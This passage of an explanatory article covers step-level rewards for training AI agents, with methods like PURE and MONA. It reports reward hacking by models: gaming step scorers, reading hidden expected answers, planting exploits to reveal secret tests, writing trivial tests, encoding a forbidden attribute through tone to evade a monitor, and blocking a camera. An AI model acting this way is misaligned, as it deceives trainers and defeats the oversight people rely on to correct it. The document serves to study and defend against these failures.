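| Lists the damaged files | +0.8 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Describes a plan for cleaning them | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Restates the plan | +0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Loads the sales without removing duplicates | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Calculates totals from the faulty table | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Writes the summary files | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

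Summing the scores gives the agent 1.7 for a failed attempt, and restating the plan ten more times would raise this to 10.7. Taking the minimum score instead gives −0.6, however often the agent repeats itself. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

They tested PURE on mathematics, using the best checkpoint from each run:

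| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, lowest score | 49.3% |
| Step scores, lowest score, with known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was about 30%. With the lowest score, the model matched the accuracy of answer-only training in about 30% of the steps. The combined method's lead is less certain, because nine-tenths of its five-point gain over right answers alone came from one competition test, AMC23, although two other models gained about three to four points.

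Using the minimum step score also delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. When step scores were the only reward, the model began to game them at step 270, eventually writing replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The scorer rated these as harmless steps because it had no information about whether more steps would follow. In the warehouse example, an agent could likewise list the files, describe its plan and stop, and its lowest step score would be +0.8. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding known answers for a tenth of the problems removed the incentive to stop without solving the problem.

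The rule has other drawbacks for agents. It penalizes the useful file listing as heavily as the faulty load, so much of the step-by-step credit disappears. It also treats an error that the agent later fixes like one that ruins the task. Finally, the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. If each score has an independent error of 0.2, the lowest of 25 equally good steps will be about 0.39 too low on average, and the lowest of 400 about 0.59. This bias grows much more slowly than the error in a sum, but it still penalizes long attempts.

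### Making rewards depend on real work

A gate withholds credit until some other condition holds, as TEV-Gym's prerequisite rule does. In programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Stricter gates are harder to game but delay the feedback. A gate that requires complete success brings back the original problem of all-fail groups.

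Trainers can also keep the outcome reward larger than everything an agent could earn from progress, as TEV-Gym does. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) addresses a related problem, where a failed attempt reaches many milestones that a successful one skips by taking another route. It gives full credit for any milestone made obsolete by a later one, so the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. The method assumes that progress is never lost, which is reasonable for a proof, where one can always return to an earlier result, but not for an agent that can overwrite its files.

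Giving progress a small weight offers little protection against gaming when every attempt fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the weight. If seven attempts earn 0 and an eighth uses a trick to earn 0.01, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. The outcome reward can correct this only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

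### Keeping the grader out of reach

Some agents attack the grader directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent found the expected answers and used them. The researchers caught it because the cheating runs passed a test case that was accidentally impossible. Storing the answers outside the agent's environment prevents this, and a deliberately impossible case can reveal leaks.

The agent shouldn't produce the evidence of its own progress either. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit when a program prints messages such as "loaded data". A separate copy of the model inserts the print commands, because the agent could otherwise print the message without loading anything.

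Hiding progress scores from an agent has a drawback, because the scores can help it while it works. One model performed better when it merely used MiRA's subgoals as a checklist. Even if a judge's instructions are hidden, the agent can learn from its rewards, over thousands of attempts, what the judge tends to score highly.

Trainers can make the judge harder to fool, though so far this has only reduced the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason before scoring with ones that don't. Agents trained with either kind earned ever higher scores from their own judge, but a much larger judge's scores showed quality collapsing with the non-reasoning judges and declining less sharply with the reasoning ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, which accepts an attempt only if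 the judge approves it in all of several queries. Repeated queries help when the judge's errors are random, but not against a phrase that reliably fools it. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad attempts at random, requiring three approvals cuts this to 2.7%, but also cuts the acceptance of good attempts from 90% to 73%.

*DR Tulu* (2025) updates its rubrics while a research agent trains, to account for new behavior. This makes scores from different stages of training harder to compare.

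### Outcome rewards are gamed too

Removing intermediate rewards doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on software tasks graded by their final result. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

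| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so METR must have detected cheating in every attempt at those tasks. METR tested a finished model, so the results don't show which rewards led it to cheat. But a trainer who used the same graders without detecting cheats would have rewarded the cheating.

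Other evaluators have had similar trouble. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents found fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues in the repositories' own version history. It also cites a study that made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Every milestone adds another check to secure against reward hacking, and building even one reliable grader takes work. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task, and one founder said achieving it took "many many iterations".

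### When a hack takes hold

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers some support for the view that rewarding progress makes cheating less attractive. The company published the study to launch a program of free credits for its training service. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met a list of requirements. They also secretly rewarded any text that contained the word "silver", and varied only how they scored the stated requirements.

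| Scoring of the stated task | Training steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| All requirements must be met | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement is enough | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | 77 |

The hack spread fastest under the all-or-nothing score, which stayed near 0 and so left "silver" as the only thing the model could improve. Partial credit for real work delayed the hack but didn't stop it. Adding a requirement that banned the letter "v", and so ruled out "silver", sped up the hack because it also made the stated task harder. The post gives one result per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

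Independent work agrees about hard tasks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a language model judging the final answers. Before training, they taught the model to produce occasional empty answers, such as a lone bracket, that fool some judges. They predicted that the model would first exploit the trick with the greatest exposure:

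exposure = answers per training step × how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 3% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model can be expected to exploit the more common trick first. Predictions made this way were right in all 12 of the main runs where hacking occurred, while predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in only six. A trainer can therefore use this calculation to check in advance which flaw in a judge most needs fixing.

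The model hacked only on problems it initially solved about 17% of the time, and not on those it initially solved about 76% of the time. On a hard problem, a successful hack is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so it gets a large advantage.

The two studies differ on whether rare hacks are safe. Prime Intellect found that even "Tuesday" went from appearing in 0.16% of stories before training to nearly half after 100 steps of rewarding it. Its starting rates all match counts out of 640 stories, so 0.16% would be a single story. Lyu and colleagues saw no hacking in 300 steps when they hadn't planted the tricks, but their learning rate was a hundred times lower, so they may have stopped too early.

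They also differ on easy tasks, where Prime Intellect's model still learned to hack. This is probably because its reward for "silver" was added to the reward for the task, so a model that had mastered the task could still earn more. With a single pass-or-fail verdict, an honest success already earns the maximum. Step scores that are simply added together create the same incentive as the "silver" bonus, so an agent can still gain by gaming them after it has learned the task. The trainer can remove this incentive by capping the scores so that every success earns the same total.

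## Whether rewarding steps keeps agents under human oversight

Most defences against reward hacking work only if someone notices the hack, which gets harder as agents take on work that people can't easily check. Some researchers therefore see rewards for individual steps as a safety measure as well as a way to speed up learning. If an agent earns reward only for actions that people understand and endorse, training is less likely to reinforce methods that nobody has checked. But many of the step scores used in agent training don't measure whether people endorse the step.

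### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post about the strategy of their research organization, Ought. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on how good its final results look. At the other, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

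To train an AI business adviser, a developer could use the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, which would teach it to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to make decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges to be good in advance.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer the second way. The practical reason is that nobody can wait 30 years to score a 30-year forecast. The safety reason is that any measure of results only approximates what people want, and for a capable enough system, corrupting the measure will eventually be easier than doing the work. The system has less opportunity to corrupt the measure if people understand what each part of it is for and judge each part on how well it does that job.

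They also doubted that developers would choose this approach. Training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. One reader of the post expected strong pressure on developers to train any process-based system this way too. Another thought limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. Arctic-SWE later gave that objection some support, because strengthening the final tests improved its agent without any step scores.

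### Predicted success is different from approval

A step score can estimate how likely the agent is to succeed, or it can record whether an overseer approves of the step. An overseer here is a person, or a model acting for one. Suppose the warehouse agent has a 40% chance of passing the verifier and considers three actions, with invented figures:

| Action | Change in the chance of passing | Overseer's view |
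|---|---|---|
| Removes the duplicate records | +20 points | Approves |
| Overwrites the expected totals that the verifier reads | +55 points | Rejects |
| Matches customers with an unfamiliar but better method | +25 points | Can't tell |

A process reward model that predicts whether the agent will pass the verifier will give its highest score to tampering with the verifier. More accurate training labels won't fix this, because tampering makes the agent more likely to pass. Such a score rewards each step that makes passing more likely, including steps that cheat.

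Most of the approaches to intermediate rewards depend on results in some way:

| What the step reward depends on | Examples | Who or what checks the agent's methods? |
|---|---|---|
| The final result or known answer | GiGPO, HCAPO, TRACE, Self-Credit, GACA | Nobody |
| Predicted success | Math-Shepherd, both AgentPRMs, *Rewarding Progress*, OPRL | Nobody |
| Reaching a chosen state | BEACON, MiRA, TEV-Gym | Nobody, although people or programs chose the states |
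| A judgment of the step itself | Human step labels, TRCA, DM-PRM | A person, a set of rules or a model |
| The agent's own judgment | Self-Guide, MISE | The agent |

Even the methods in the fourth row don't fully separate approval from results. TRCA and DM-PRM add their step scores to the ordinary outcome reward, and DM-PRM's judge can see whether the attempt succeeded. Human step labels come closest to pure approval, but an agent trained on them can still learn to take an approved step because it sets up a trick that increases its reward later.

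### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") that removes the incentive to set up such tricks. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

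reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

With MONA, it learns to maximize only

reward now + overseer's approval of this action

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The trainer adds this approval to any immediate reward.
4. The trainer uses the total to update that action alone, so later rewards never count towards earlier actions.

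The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that will be useful later. But it learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer, and it gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer wouldn't reward in advance.

Both parts of MONA matter. Choudhury's AgentPRM also scores responses one at a time, but its scores predict the final result, which brings back the incentives that MONA removes. This is why Farquhar and colleagues rule out step labels based on observed consequences.

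### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score, which counted ten times as much, depended on how many of the agent's own tests the code passed. The table uses invented results to show the incentive this created.

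| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The agent with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. As the table shows, MONA didn't reward thorough tests either. It only removed the incentive to avoid them, so its success probably depended partly on the model's existing tendencies.

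In the second test, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, it described the debt-to-income ratio as "very low". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it described an "extremely low margin". The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using that information.

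The third test used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected the box falling in. An agent that blocked the camera could push in both boxes and collect two rewards. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval scores noisier, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

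These results show that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence about long agent tasks. Both language-model tests had only two steps. The grid task was longer, but the researchers calculated its approval scores from a policy that already behaved well, which a trainer wouldn't have for a new task. A fourth test, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

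### Keeping results out of the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tried approving each loan summary according to the decision that a frozen model made from it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though the trainer updated each action separately. They rank ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
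2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes that estimate.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The team expects the second option to be the right choice in many cases. The third can already go wrong if traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. *Rewarding Progress* is close to the fifth option, because it scores a step by how much the step helps another model succeed.

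DM-PRM could move closer to the second option if its judge saw the log only up to the step in question and the trainer dropped the outcome advantage. But the judge would lose information that probably made its shopping scores more accurate, and the agent would lose the signal that taught it when to buy.

### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy just because it works. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. The unfamiliar matching method in the warehouse example would be difficult or impossible to learn for the same reason.

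In theory, MONA could avoid any loss of performance. If the overseer's approval equals the best possible policy's expected result, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals an expert's expected result, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who could estimate those values accurately would already know most of what the agent needed to learn. A trainer can compromise by letting the agent optimize over a few steps at a time, which usually improves performance but leaves room for short multi-step hacks.

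The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. That judgment came before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then temporarily paused some reinforcement learning while it strengthened its monitoring and research environments, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

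### Rewarding actions and rewarding written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehavior. In mathematics, a process reward model usually scores the reasoning, because the written steps are the solution. With an agent, a trainer can score the actions without scoring the reasoning.

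Scoring the reasoning can make it a worse guide to what the agent will do. If an agent loses reward for writing that it plans to tamper with a test, it can learn to drop the plan, or to keep the plan and stop mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their loan test is only partial evidence for this, because the agent hid nationality even when a programming mistake rewarded mentioning it. The pressure to make profitable decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal.

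In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for safer training. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*).

OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident when graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

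Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't shield it completely from training, because GRPO reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt along with the actions. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 didn't meaningfully reduce how well monitors could predict behavior. But OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning text, and predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. That prediction relies on indirect measures, which the researchers call imperfect.

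An overseer who sees only an agent's actions may struggle to judge them. For example, deleting a table could be a sensible cleanup or a serious mistake. The agent could explain its actions to the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can learn to write persuasive explanations for bad actions.

### Who can check every step

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from earning undeserved reward with a single action. In the programming test, for instance, the agent could still have written code that hard-coded the expected answers. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. That is hard to achieve for the warehouse agent, which might write and run a 500-line program in one step. Splitting the program into smaller steps would make each one easier to check, but the overseer would have more steps to check.

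People can't do this checking at the scale of agent training. If a person spends 30 seconds on each step, reviewing eight attempts of 100 steps takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Doing this for each of 10,000 tasks takes about 67,000 hours, which costs about $6.7 million at $100 an hour. Attempts of 500 steps would cost five times as much, even if later steps were no harder to understand.

A model can check steps much more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's automated monitoring of training runs and evaluations that use tools adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors, according to Help Net Security. That system looks for misbehavior and doesn't score how useful each step is, so approving steps could take a different amount of computation. The agent would also be seeking the model's approval instead of a person's, so people would have to check a sample of the model's judgments to know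 whether they agreed with it.

Approving steps one at a time can also miss a harmful pattern across several steps. MONA removes the reward for planning such a pattern, but an agent may still follow one because of habits from earlier training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after failures that its existing tests had missed, and began monitoring whole attempts before restoring limited access.
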